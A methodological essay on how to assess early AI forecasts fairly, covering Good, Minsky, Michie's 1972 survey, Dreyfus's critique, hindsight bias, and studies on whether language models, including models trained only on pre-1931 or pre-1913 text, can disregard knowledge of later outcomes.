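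His reasons are less satisfactory. He mentioned the huge number of neurons in the human brain as a point against the idea. In its favour, he said that electronic parts might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, that evolution was wasteful and blind compared with human design, and that programs had already had limited success. These are sensible reasons to think an artificial brain was possible, but they do not show why it should take twenty years, or why the estimate should be accurate to within a factor of one and a half. We can make this criticism without knowing what happened after 1959.

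In 1962 Good suggested that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. From there, he argued, it would be much easier to reach the intelligence of a human baby, and then of a baby Newton, because evolution had spent billions of years getting to the baby but only about a million of them in human form. This comes close to Moravec's paradox, which was stated some twenty years later. It should also have made Good wary of treating draughts programs as a sign of progress, but he cited them as a reason to take intelligent machines seriously and guessed that the whole process would be over in sixteen years.

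By 1965, Good had moved his date later. In that year's article, he expected the achievements of people and computers working closely together to attract large grants by about 1980, which would then pay for further development. An ultraintelligent machine in 1978 would be unlikely on that timeline. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected one within a few decades, but his central date was sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962.

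Good made this change eight years before 1978, so he was not simply reacting to a missed deadline. He deserves credit for that and for widening his range. A sceptic could reply that the machine was no closer in 1970 than in 1959, since the expected wait had grown from twenty years to twenty-four. Both points are fair. Good was right to revise his estimate, but someone whose predicted date keeps moving later has reason to widen the range by more than he did.

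All four forecasts failed, since nobody had built such a machine by 2004, when the last range ended. But this is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than the figure of 30 to 1 suggests. One person made all four forecasts, relied on many of the same assumptions each time, and claimed very little certainty for some of the forecasts. If "more probable than not" meant 55 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong 45 per cent of the time.

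The assessor should take the same care where Good now looks right. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly from rewards and punishments, and to be good with language. The assessor should judge this forecast by his argument for it, even though it sounds far-sighted today. Good pointed out that the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel, while an ordinary computer leaves most of its parts idle. He also allowed that fast, reliable components might make parallel working unnecessary. That was a reasonable case for neural networks in 1965. His suggestion to connect the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters didn't catch on, but the assessor should judge it by his reasons too.

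## Compare the forecaster with contemporaries and critics

Comparing a forecaster with contemporaries shows what competent people believed at the time, so the assessor does not have to imagine a person of ordinary skill, as a patent court does. Minsky's 1967 forecast would look reckless if most of his colleagues had seen the same evidence and expected human-level AI to take a century, but ordinary if they had expected it in twenty years. The comparison does not show that contemporaries had good reasons for their beliefs, since researchers who read the same papers and worked in the same few laboratories could easily share a mistake.

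Famous quotations are a poor basis for the comparison. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI would arrive, and he thinks sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people were more likely to publish, remember or quote some predictions than others.

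Suppose ten researchers in a field expect human-level AI within twenty years and the other ninety expect it later. If half of the ten publish a date, but only one in thirty of the ninety do, readers will find five bold forecasts and three cautious ones. The bold view accounts for more than 60 per cent of the published forecasts, though only 10 per cent of the researchers hold it. When the bold forecasts fail, the imbalance grows, because writers looking for examples of misplaced confidence cite those five and omit the three cautious ones.

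The best-known collection of old forecasts does not solve this problem. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compiled it from published statements. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counted only eleven predictions in it from before 1980, excluding a 1972 survey that the collection seems to list twice. She also notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than people's views in general.

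The later forecasts come from a narrow circle too. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (He counts 29 other forecasts, which must be a slip for 19.) MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews, and one of its founders belonged to the futurist group. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew different people would have found different forecasts, and he found several missing ones himself. Nobody can tell from this collection what a typical AI researcher of the 1960s expected.

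### What researchers expected in 1972

A survey is better evidence because it includes people who would never have published a date. The earliest known survey was carried out by Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary of the results, says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to show that he did. Michie first gave the questionnaire to a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972, and then sent it to a larger group.

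That group consisted of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", according to Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. He asked them how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
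|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The median answer was 50 years.

Grace puts the number of respondents at 63, not 67. Most likely, 67 people took part and a few skipped this question. Michie writes of "those replying" to another question, on whether machines might take over human affairs, which suggests that not everyone answered every question. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, took the figures 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 from his graph. They label these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The percentages in the table do not exactly fit 62, 63 or 67 respondents, though they would fit 60. These differences involve only a few people and don't affect the main result.

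The median is less precise than it looks because the questionnaire seems to have offered only five options. A person who expected AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. If the actual estimates of the people who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, which would put AI in 2014.

On the same assumption, about a third of the respondents expected human-level AI by 1997, thirty years after Minsky wrote "within a generation". His date was earlier than most of theirs, but plenty of people in the field would have accepted it. We can't tell from the survey whether his confidence was unusual, because Michie does not seem to have asked people how sure they were.

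Michie also did not explain how he chose the survey's participants or say how many people declined. Some participants may have become less hopeful after 1967. By 1972 Michie knew that James Lighthill's critical report on British AI research was about to threaten his funding. In his article he called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". The survey is good evidence about 1972, weaker evidence about 1967, and very weak evidence about the years just after Dartmouth.

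Michie's 1972 survey contradicts some common beliefs about early AI. In a 1970 Life article, Darrach reported that other researchers found Minsky's supposed timetable of three to eight years a little wishful, but that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Only about a quarter of Michie's respondents expected human-level AI even within twenty years. Darrach may have exaggerated again, or he may have talked mainly to enthusiasts.

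Müller and Bostrom write that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people are asked. Michie's 1972 survey, which they reproduce, does not fit that pattern. Grace found that its median date was further away than that of almost every later survey up to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, 24 years ahead. The researchers surveyed in 1972 thus expected a longer wait.

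Contemporaries can also show that an idea is older than its name. Michie wrote that robotics looks like the simplest problem in AI but is really the most complex. He explained that a lifetime of practice makes everyone a "Grandmaster" at walking around and handling objects, so people assume these tasks are simple because they feel simple. Much of what people later called Moravec's paradox was therefore in print by February 1973. An assessor may fault a forecaster for overlooking it in 1975, but not in 1955.

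### Cautious researchers

Some prominent researchers expressed doubts in public, though writers quote them much less often than Minsky or Simon. Muehlhauser reprints long passages from Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal. On a panel in 1961, Shannon described a friend's chart that arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. People at one end saw computers as "merely glorified slide rules", while people at the other thought computers were already close to thinking. The friend had placed Shannon slightly on the believers' side of the centre.

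Shannon said that if the brain was a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But the imitation might be very slow, and it required an exact description of the brain, which nobody had. He also thought brains and computers worked very differently. One wrong connection could stop a computer from working properly, whereas the brain's wiring seemed partly random and could survive a good deal of damage. Computers did one small operation at a time, while many neurons were active at once. He concluded that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one in which no single component had a simple, easily described job.

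Shannon wrote in a 1963 article that he expected "remarkable advances" over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, which guides a program's search with rules of thumb. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in that time without a breakthrough in brain science. The nets had a few thousand neurons at most, while he estimated that the human brain had ten billion. Quoting only his 1961 remarks, which sound like a prediction of modern neural networks, makes him look more far-sighted than he was.

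He was consistently cautious about timing and doubted that human-level AI was near, though he did not doubt that the research was worthwhile. In 1963 he said that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. But he also warned that forecasts of technology are usually too conservative because people extrapolate in a straight line.

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, is harder to classify. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. He thought this might leave five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His range therefore ran from about 1975 to well beyond 2400. Its early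 end was close to the most optimistic forecasts of the time, but his milestone was less demanding than human-level AI.

People who weren't AI experts could also resist the optimists. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, opened a lecture for the 1961 panel by saying he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy called his picture "static" and "almost completely false". Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read printed letters faster than a person. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the same machine with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas.

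Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" His question also applies to Minsky's 1967 forecast, whose weak point was its timing. Minsky took part in the 1961 discussion, so an assessor can assume that he knew of Pierce's objection when he called himself "convinced".

Muehlhauser found only a few pessimistic forecasts from early AI scientists, though he had limited time to look. These show that respected people disagreed about the pace of progress, but not that most of them shared Shannon's view.

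### Right for bad reasons

Critics outside AI research went further than Shannon. One of the earliest, the librarian Mortimer Taube, published a book against AI in 1961. Muehlhauser stopped reading it after four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive.

Taube's first main argument was that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes machine intelligence impossible. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable rules and can express basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. But as Muehlhauser points out, human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem. Taube therefore needed to explain why machines could not be intelligent too, and Muehlhauser found no such explanation.

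Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because the elements of one language do not match those of another one for one. He was right about the mismatch, but he offered little reason beyond another appeal to Gödel to think that a computer could not have something like intuition. He then seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play games such as checkers.

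Taube's pessimism matched what happened next, but he was right by luck rather than sound reasoning. The government's advisers declared machine translation a failure five years after his book appeared, and human-level AI did not arrive in the following decades. When a field stalls, everyone who predicted it would stall looks right, whatever their reasons.

Selection effects make this problem worse. People still read the critics who seem to have been right, but have mostly forgotten those who said computers would never do things that they soon did. Comparing famous critics with famous optimists therefore makes the critics of the time look wiser than they were as a group.

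### Dreyfus's case against AI

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert to assess its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. His resulting paper compared AI research to alchemy.

Dreyfus (1965) wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that the field showed a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He supported this with examples from the researchers' own publications. Newell and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, but in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. A researcher whose program proved geometry theorems had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three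 years, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how hard it was.

Researchers tended to treat each early success as a first step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that a man who climbs a tree could claim by the same logic to have made progress towards the moon. To explain why the progress had stopped, he described three human abilities that he thought programs lacked:

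- *Fringe consciousness* is the ability to take account of things without attending to them. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts working through possible moves. Newell and his colleagues themselves thought that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, which Dreyfus took as evidence that the player does not find the rook by searching the board.
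- *Telling the essential from the inessential* allows people to see how a problem is structured. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had described a program that planned logical proofs by ignoring minor differences between formulas. But they had sorted its twelve operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones themselves, so they had supplied the insight.
- *Tolerance of ambiguity* allows people to make a meaning only as precise as they need. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and something very different to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

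Many researchers were confident because they assumed that human thought consists of simple, definite steps, which they only had to find. Dreyfus answered with the example of a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer can solve the equations that describe this process one step at a time, but the chemicals don't go through those steps. Similarly, the brain could obey the laws of physics without searching through lists of possibilities.

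His last argument was about how much information might be relevant in everyday life. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance. But the race might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left them out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

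Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas and said what he expected in each:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | Using natural language, solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, basic logic | Good, with the field's only unqualified successes |
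| Complex formal | Chess, go, difficult mathematical proofs | Limited |

He set no date for anything to happen or fail to happen. Most of his paper describes a problem with a whole approach, which Armstrong and his co-authors call an issue rather than a timeline. An issue can undermine someone else's reasons for expecting AI soon, but we cannot compare it directly with Minsky's date.

### Two opinions of Dreyfus

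Historians disagree about the paper. Pamela McCorduck's account left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about the state of AI and deserved to be ignored. Daniel Crevier's account suggested that Dreyfus was right on many points, although he overstated some of them and took an unhelpful tone. Powell notes that McCorduck and Crevier were both insiders whose histories tended to celebrate the field's pioneers. That could help explain McCorduck's verdict, but it doesn't explain why Crevier's was more favourable.

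Muehlhauser expected to agree with McCorduck, because he doubted that Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written a dissertation on Heidegger, would have much to say about AI. After reading Dreyfus's paper, he sided firmly with Crevier. He thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and guesses that he would have found them compelling at the time.

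Muehlhauser also admits that he "will never know" how the paper reads to someone unaware of the next fifty years of AI. Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome give more weight to the evidence that fits it, so this is a serious difficulty. Muehlhauser was considering writing a detailed explanation of his verdict, but had not done so when he published his study. His opinion is useful as the impression of a careful reader, but the arguments still need checking one by one.

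An assessor can ask three questions about any critic:

- Did the evidence of the time support the critic's reasons?
- Could an outsider have told this critic from the mistaken ones?
- Did the claim cover all digital computers, or only programs that follow hand-written rules?

### Were the reasons good in 1965?

Dreyfus had good evidence from four areas of research that early success did not reliably lead to further success. Several of the people he quoted were specialists who had lost hope in their own methods. His point about the twelve logical operations was also strong, because he identified work that the program's designers had done for it. A few years later, it was also worth asking how much of SHRDLU's work Winograd had done, since he had chosen its world and supplied all its concepts.

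Dreyfus went well beyond this evidence when he said what computers could not do. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long reply called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In it, he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one would. The criticism is fair for parts of Dreyfus's paper. On the horse race, for example, Dreyfus considered only a program that examines every possible factor explicitly and a program that leaves some out by rule. He did not show that these were the only possibilities.

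He was also inconsistent about how firm his conclusion was. He wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get, and he conceded that nobody could set a limit on how closely rules of thumb might approximate human results. But he then argued that some of the information people use was inaccessible to any mechanical system. Only the cautious version followed from his evidence in 1965.

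### Could an outsider have recognised a good critic?

An outsider in 1965 had some ways to distinguish Dreyfus's criticism from Taube's. She could use Dreyfus's references to confirm that researchers had made the forecasts he quoted and that their programs had fallen short. She could also ask whether each critic's argument would prove that brains cannot think. Taube had no answer to this, whereas Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical system and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it.

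These checks would have shown that Dreyfus was the better critic, but not that he was right. To decide that, she would have had to judge a technical dispute in which the best-known experts opposed him. Brey reports that Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously. Muehlhauser found that the AI community otherwise hardly responded, and that those who did often misrepresented Dreyfus in ways a reader could detect by checking the original. Poor replies are only a modest reason to take a critic more seriously, because experts also reply carelessly to bad critics.

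Muehlhauser describes several ways he might have gone wrong in the 1960s. He might have found Dreyfus persuasive but assumed the experts must have seen a technical flaw, or he might never have read a philosopher's attack on famous computer scientists. He thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study he could well have believed the optimists, and that with more than 40 he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. These figures are guesses by someone who knows how things turned out. Still, it is reasonable to expect more from an official deciding whether to fund AI research than from a casual reader.

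### Which claim did Dreyfus make?

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser thinks he was using the term loosely and meant a digital computer programmed by the methods of symbolic AI. The interpretation matters because the claim about symbolic AI has held up well, while the claim about digital computers in general has failed.

The paper gives this reading some support. Most of its arguments concern programs that search explicitly through lists of moves, facts or features. Dreyfus also wrote that the only way to make a computer understand a natural language was to program it to learn about the world. But he added that appealing to learning did not avoid the difficulty, because learning a language already required the human abilities he had described.

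Other passages are hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. According to the summary, significant progress in the two difficult areas must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Later Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer cannot cope with real ambiguity "by its very nature as a discrete machine", and he placed his long-term hopes in "non-digital automata". He also applied his criticism to pattern-recognition programs that combined probabilities or generated their own tests, which did not simply follow hand-written rules. He seems usually to have meant the term "digital computer" literally.

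In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished researchers who wanted computers to manipulate symbols from those who wanted to simulate the interactions of neurons. The 1965 paper does not organise its argument around that distinction, so reading the distinction back into it would be the kind of anachronism that Skinner criticised.

Dreyfus's broad claim about what digital computers cannot do is false. In 2026, they translate between languages, hold long conversations and recognise distorted images, all tasks in the area he called totally intractable. They have also proved famous mathematical conjectures, in an area where he expected only limited success.

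The narrow claim, that programs searching through explicit rules and facts would not master ordinary language and perception, has held up much better. Symbolic AI never mastered them. The systems that eventually did were neural networks, which learned from enormous numbers of examples instead of relying on people to write down everything that might affect the meaning of a sentence.

A defender of Dreyfus could propose a third reading, in which intelligence requires a process unlike symbolic search, but a digital computer might simulate that process. Dreyfus allowed for something like this when he discussed simulating the brain, and neural networks on digital chips loosely fit the description. But he meant solving the brain's physical equations, which he said would take prohibitively long. He did not foresee that a much simpler network, which ignores most of the brain's chemistry, would be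 enough. This reading therefore supports his view of what was possible in principle, but not his view of what digital computers could achieve in practice.

The narrow claim succeeded and the broad one failed, but neither outcome shows whether the claim was reasonable in 1965. The narrow claim is the one that matters for judging Minsky's forecast, and the evidence for it was already in print. In 1965 Dreyfus had argued in detail that success with games and mathematics did not carry over to ordinary language. Two years later, Minsky cited that success among the grounds for his forecast. He was entitled to disagree with Dreyfus, but he gives no reason for disagreeing in the passage containing the forecast.

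## Keep the outcome out of the assessment

Even after recording the forecast, rebuilding the evidence and comparing contemporaries, an assessor still knows what happened next. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's paper convincing, but he could not tell what he would have thought of it without fifty years of later knowledge. To keep the outcome from influencing the assessment, an assessor can ask people who do not know it, tell a language model to ignore it, or use a language model whose training text predates it.

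### Readers who do not know the outcome

In a blind assessment, someone who knows the case prepares a packet of evidence for readers who do not. She replaces the names of people, laboratories and programs with letters and turns dates into intervals, so that 1967 becomes "year 0". She also removes judgmental labels such as "AI winter" and "toy domain", which would reveal much about the outcome. The readers estimate how likely the forecast was to come true, rate the argument for it and say which items of evidence mattered most. Finally, they say whether they recognised the case, and she separately analyses the answers of those who did.

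The preparer's own hindsight can influence which evidence she puts in the packet. She can limit this by including everything on the dated evidence list that the forecaster knew or could have found, and by asking a colleague who disagrees with her about the forecaster to look for omissions. Finding readers who don't know the outcome is harder, because most people who can judge a technical argument from the 1960s have picked up some history of AI. Engineers from other fields are less likely to know the outcome but may miss technical points.

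The preparer can also measure how much knowing the outcome would sway readers of this packet. As in Fischhoff's experiment on the Gurkha war, she randomly assigns readers to three groups. One is told no outcome, another that the forecast came true, and the third that it failed. She asks them all to estimate, from the evidence alone, how likely the forecast was to come true. Suppose the groups' average estimates are 40, 52 and 34 per cent. They all read the same evidence, so apart from chance, the 18-point gap between the last two groups comes from the outcomes they were told. She can use the 6-point gap between the first and third groups as a rough guide to how much to distrust the verdicts of people who knew the forecast had failed.

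She needs about 63 readers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, if individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. She also has to deceive at least one group and tell them the truth afterwards. A gap near zero is reassuring only if the readers believed the outcome she gave them.

The main difficulty with famous AI forecasts is that readers won't believe a false outcome. The war Fischhoff used was obscure, but nobody would believe that a machine reached human-level intelligence by 1997, even if the packet left out the names. Readers in 2026 also know that computers can hold conversations, which may make an old forecast about language look more sensible than it did in 1990. The preparer could move the case to another field, such as a chemical process that works in a flask and may or may not work in a factory, but her readers would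 then be judging an analogy without the technical details that should decide the matter.

It may work better to break a famous forecast into smaller questions whose answers few people know. In 1955 Minsky suggested that a program could use diagrams to guide geometry proofs. Most readers don't know whether anyone built such a program within four years, so they could believe either answer. Readers can use questions like this to judge how promising the methods looked at the time, but not how likely human-level AI was.

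### Telling a language model to ignore what it has learned

A language model that is told the year is 1967 and asked what it expects may still draw on knowledge of the outcome, because its training text also covers the following decades. Its advantages over 190 readers are that it costs less and can take in a very long evidence list.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can disregard their knowledge of events after a given date when told to. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when all the questions were still open. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after all the models' training data ended. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on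 both sets.

They did better on the questions whose answers were in their training data. Li and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets and left 52 per cent. The remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.067 and 0.097. (The paper gives a gap of 0.13 elsewhere, which probably comes from runs without the instruction.)

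The later questions were not much harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions that resolved in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek's score of 0.136 was better than GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that resolved after both models' training data ended.

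The instruction closed 91 per cent of the gap for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If they are right, this method is poorly suited to the early AI forecasts, because people have retold their failure for decades.

### Why compliant reasoning can still use later knowledge

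Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues checked the written reasoning for facts from after the cutoff and found none in 98.8 per cent of cases for the reasoning models and 98.2 per cent for the others. The reasoning models had a larger gap even though their explanations included such facts slightly less often.

A check of this kind finds facts from after a forecast, but knowing the outcome can also affect which earlier facts a model mentions and how much weight it gives them. A model asked about Minsky's 1967 forecast might cite the failure of machine translation and Dreyfus's paper, but leave out the program that learned to play checkers. Everything it cited would predate the forecast, but its knowledge of the outcome would still have influenced the selection.

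The written steps may also not be what produced the answer. Li and colleagues asked a Gemini model whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. The model wrote that "around 10–20%" was a rough anchor based on past wars, then answered 4 per cent. There may have been a legitimate reason to go lower, but we cannot tell by checking the steps for later facts.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) examined what triggers models' knowledge of later events. Jia gave fifteen models monthly snapshots of American economic data, exactly as published at the time, and asked them which way things would go. Some snapshots carried the true date, some had no date or other identifying context, and some carried a date that was wrong by five and a half years. Jia then compared how often the models made pessimistic calls in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and in calm years.

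Adding only the date to a disguised snapshot significantly widened the difference in pessimism between crisis and calm months in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025. It had no significant effect in the three 2024 models where Jia could measure it. When the date was wrong, the models' pessimism tended to match the date instead of the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

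Some of this could be legitimate, because people in late 2008 also knew they were in a crisis. Jia accepts that the effect shows knowledge of the period, not necessarily the outcome. But the false dates show that a model can respond to the story associated with a year rather than to the evidence it was given. For "1967", much of that story comes from later histories of AI.

Jia's results also suggest that hiding the date may not be enough to disguise a case. In most models, the surrounding context had no measurable effect once the date was restored. But in GPT-5.4-mini, restoring the date widened the difference by 14.4 points, and restoring the context widened it by another 19.4, so hiding only the date may hide less than half of what gives the case away. Human readers may respond to different clues, so this result may not apply to them.

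Better instructions help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write one short sentence stating their cutoff, then another recalling relevant facts with their years, before answering. On questions that depended on a later event without mentioning it, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 per cent. Three models still failed on 29 to 41 per cent of these questions, even with the best prompt for each. A request to judge an old forecast is this kind of question, because the outcome affects the answer even when the request doesn't mention it.

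Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on the same questions to 25 per cent. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up more facts from after the cutoff. Step-by-step thinking did help another model, Llama 3.3, when the question was only whether a named event had happened.

An assessor can test whether a model has learned the outcome by asking for it. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give a model only a name and a date, ask for the result, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Asked whether Kodak's shares rose or fell on 29 July 2020, Llama 3.3 gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. An assessor could similarly ask whether Minsky's 1967 forecast came true, though an answer of "unknown" may only reflect caution. A model that answers correctly should not serve as a blind reader. It can still help with tasks such as finding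 documents or checking their dates, as long as the assessor does not rely on its estimate of how probable the forecast was.

### Models trained only on old text

A historical language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, should have no later knowledge to suppress. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, and their paper *A Language Model from 1913* also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team of economic historians. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, lists the family's five cutoff dates.

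| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. The builders first collect old books, newspapers, journals and other documents, and remove anything that seems to come from after the cutoff. Nearly all of the old text exists only on paper, so software has to transcribe scans of it. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but they found it sometimes inserts modern facts.

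At this stage the model can only continue a text, so the builders train it further to answer questions, which can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used modern Claude models to grade talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. This left an earlier version "speaking in listicles". Luo and colleagues were stricter, and trained only on answers made up of words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the". They still had a modern model write the first thousand questions.

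### How later text gets in

Wrong dates are a common source of leakage. TypewriterLM produced facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that the catalogue dated by the year the series began. Kocur (2026) found eleven volumes of Proust, in a translation from the late 1930s, in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of Polish text meant to end in 1918. The library had classified the works by literary period rather than translation date. In a forum exchange about modern text entering historical models through wrong dates (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich, one of Ranke-4B's builders, said the team dropped documents with doubtful dates and used the latest date when there were several candidates.

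It is also easy to remove text that should stay. Kocur's search for later years turned up a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and an encyclopedia in which the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage in two ways. First, they measured the probability each model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events from around the cutoff onwards, but a modern model did not. Second, they asked the models to explain events and give the year. Talkie correctly answered 34.5 per cent of the questions about events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM at most 6.2 per cent. For events after the cutoff, no model got more than 0.1 per cent fully right, or more than 0.9 per cent by a looser standard.

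Those low figures are only moderately reassuring, because a model that fails to recall most of the events its training data should cover could also fail to recall later events that slipped into that data. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, despite their filter. Later attitudes would be harder to detect than later facts.

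Historical models are also better at some tasks than others. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions for *Chronologic* about English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. When the task was to fill in a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the authentic wording the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, against 10.8 per cent for a much larger modern model. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not match commercial models. Comparing the probabilities a historical model assigns to prepared answers is therefore probably safer than asking it for an essay on the future of computing.

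### What such a model can establish

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who talked to talkie largely stopped rating people of a century ago as more committed to kindness and honesty than people today, while the other group barely changed. The paper sets out four conditions for drawing valid conclusions from such experiments, and they apply to judging forecasts too:

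- *Historical grounding*: the researcher has to say which texts the model learned from and what they can represent.
- *Temporal integrity*: the cutoff has to hold for the whole system, including later training, prompts and any search tool. Asking the model whether it knows about later events does not establish this.
- *Interaction specification*: the researcher has to record the prompts and how she chose among the answers. Someone who rewords a question until the model sounds doubtful has produced the doubt herself.
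- *Comparative attribution*: a historical model differs from a modern one in size, style and ability as well as in its cutoff, so a difference in their answers need not come from the cutoff.

Yakura and colleagues warn that even if all four hold, talking to the model does not establish what people of the time believed. The model is trained on text that people published and libraries kept. For AI forecasts, this reintroduces the selection effect in published dates. A model trained on text up to 1972 would have seen magazine articles about thinking machines, but not the private views of the researchers who told Michie that they expected to wait fifty years or more.

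### A model for 1955 to 1973

No conversational model seems to have a cutoff in the years when early AI researchers made their best-known forecasts. Luo and colleagues and Kocur list no text-generating model with a cutoff between 1946 and 1999. The closest models are the StoriesLM family, small models trained on old newspapers, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. They can represent a text or fill in a missing word, but cannot hold a conversation or work through an argument.

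The main obstacle is copyright. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. Many American works from the next three decades are also out of copyright because nobody renewed it, but someone would have to check each title. For the rest, the builders would need licences or some other legal basis.

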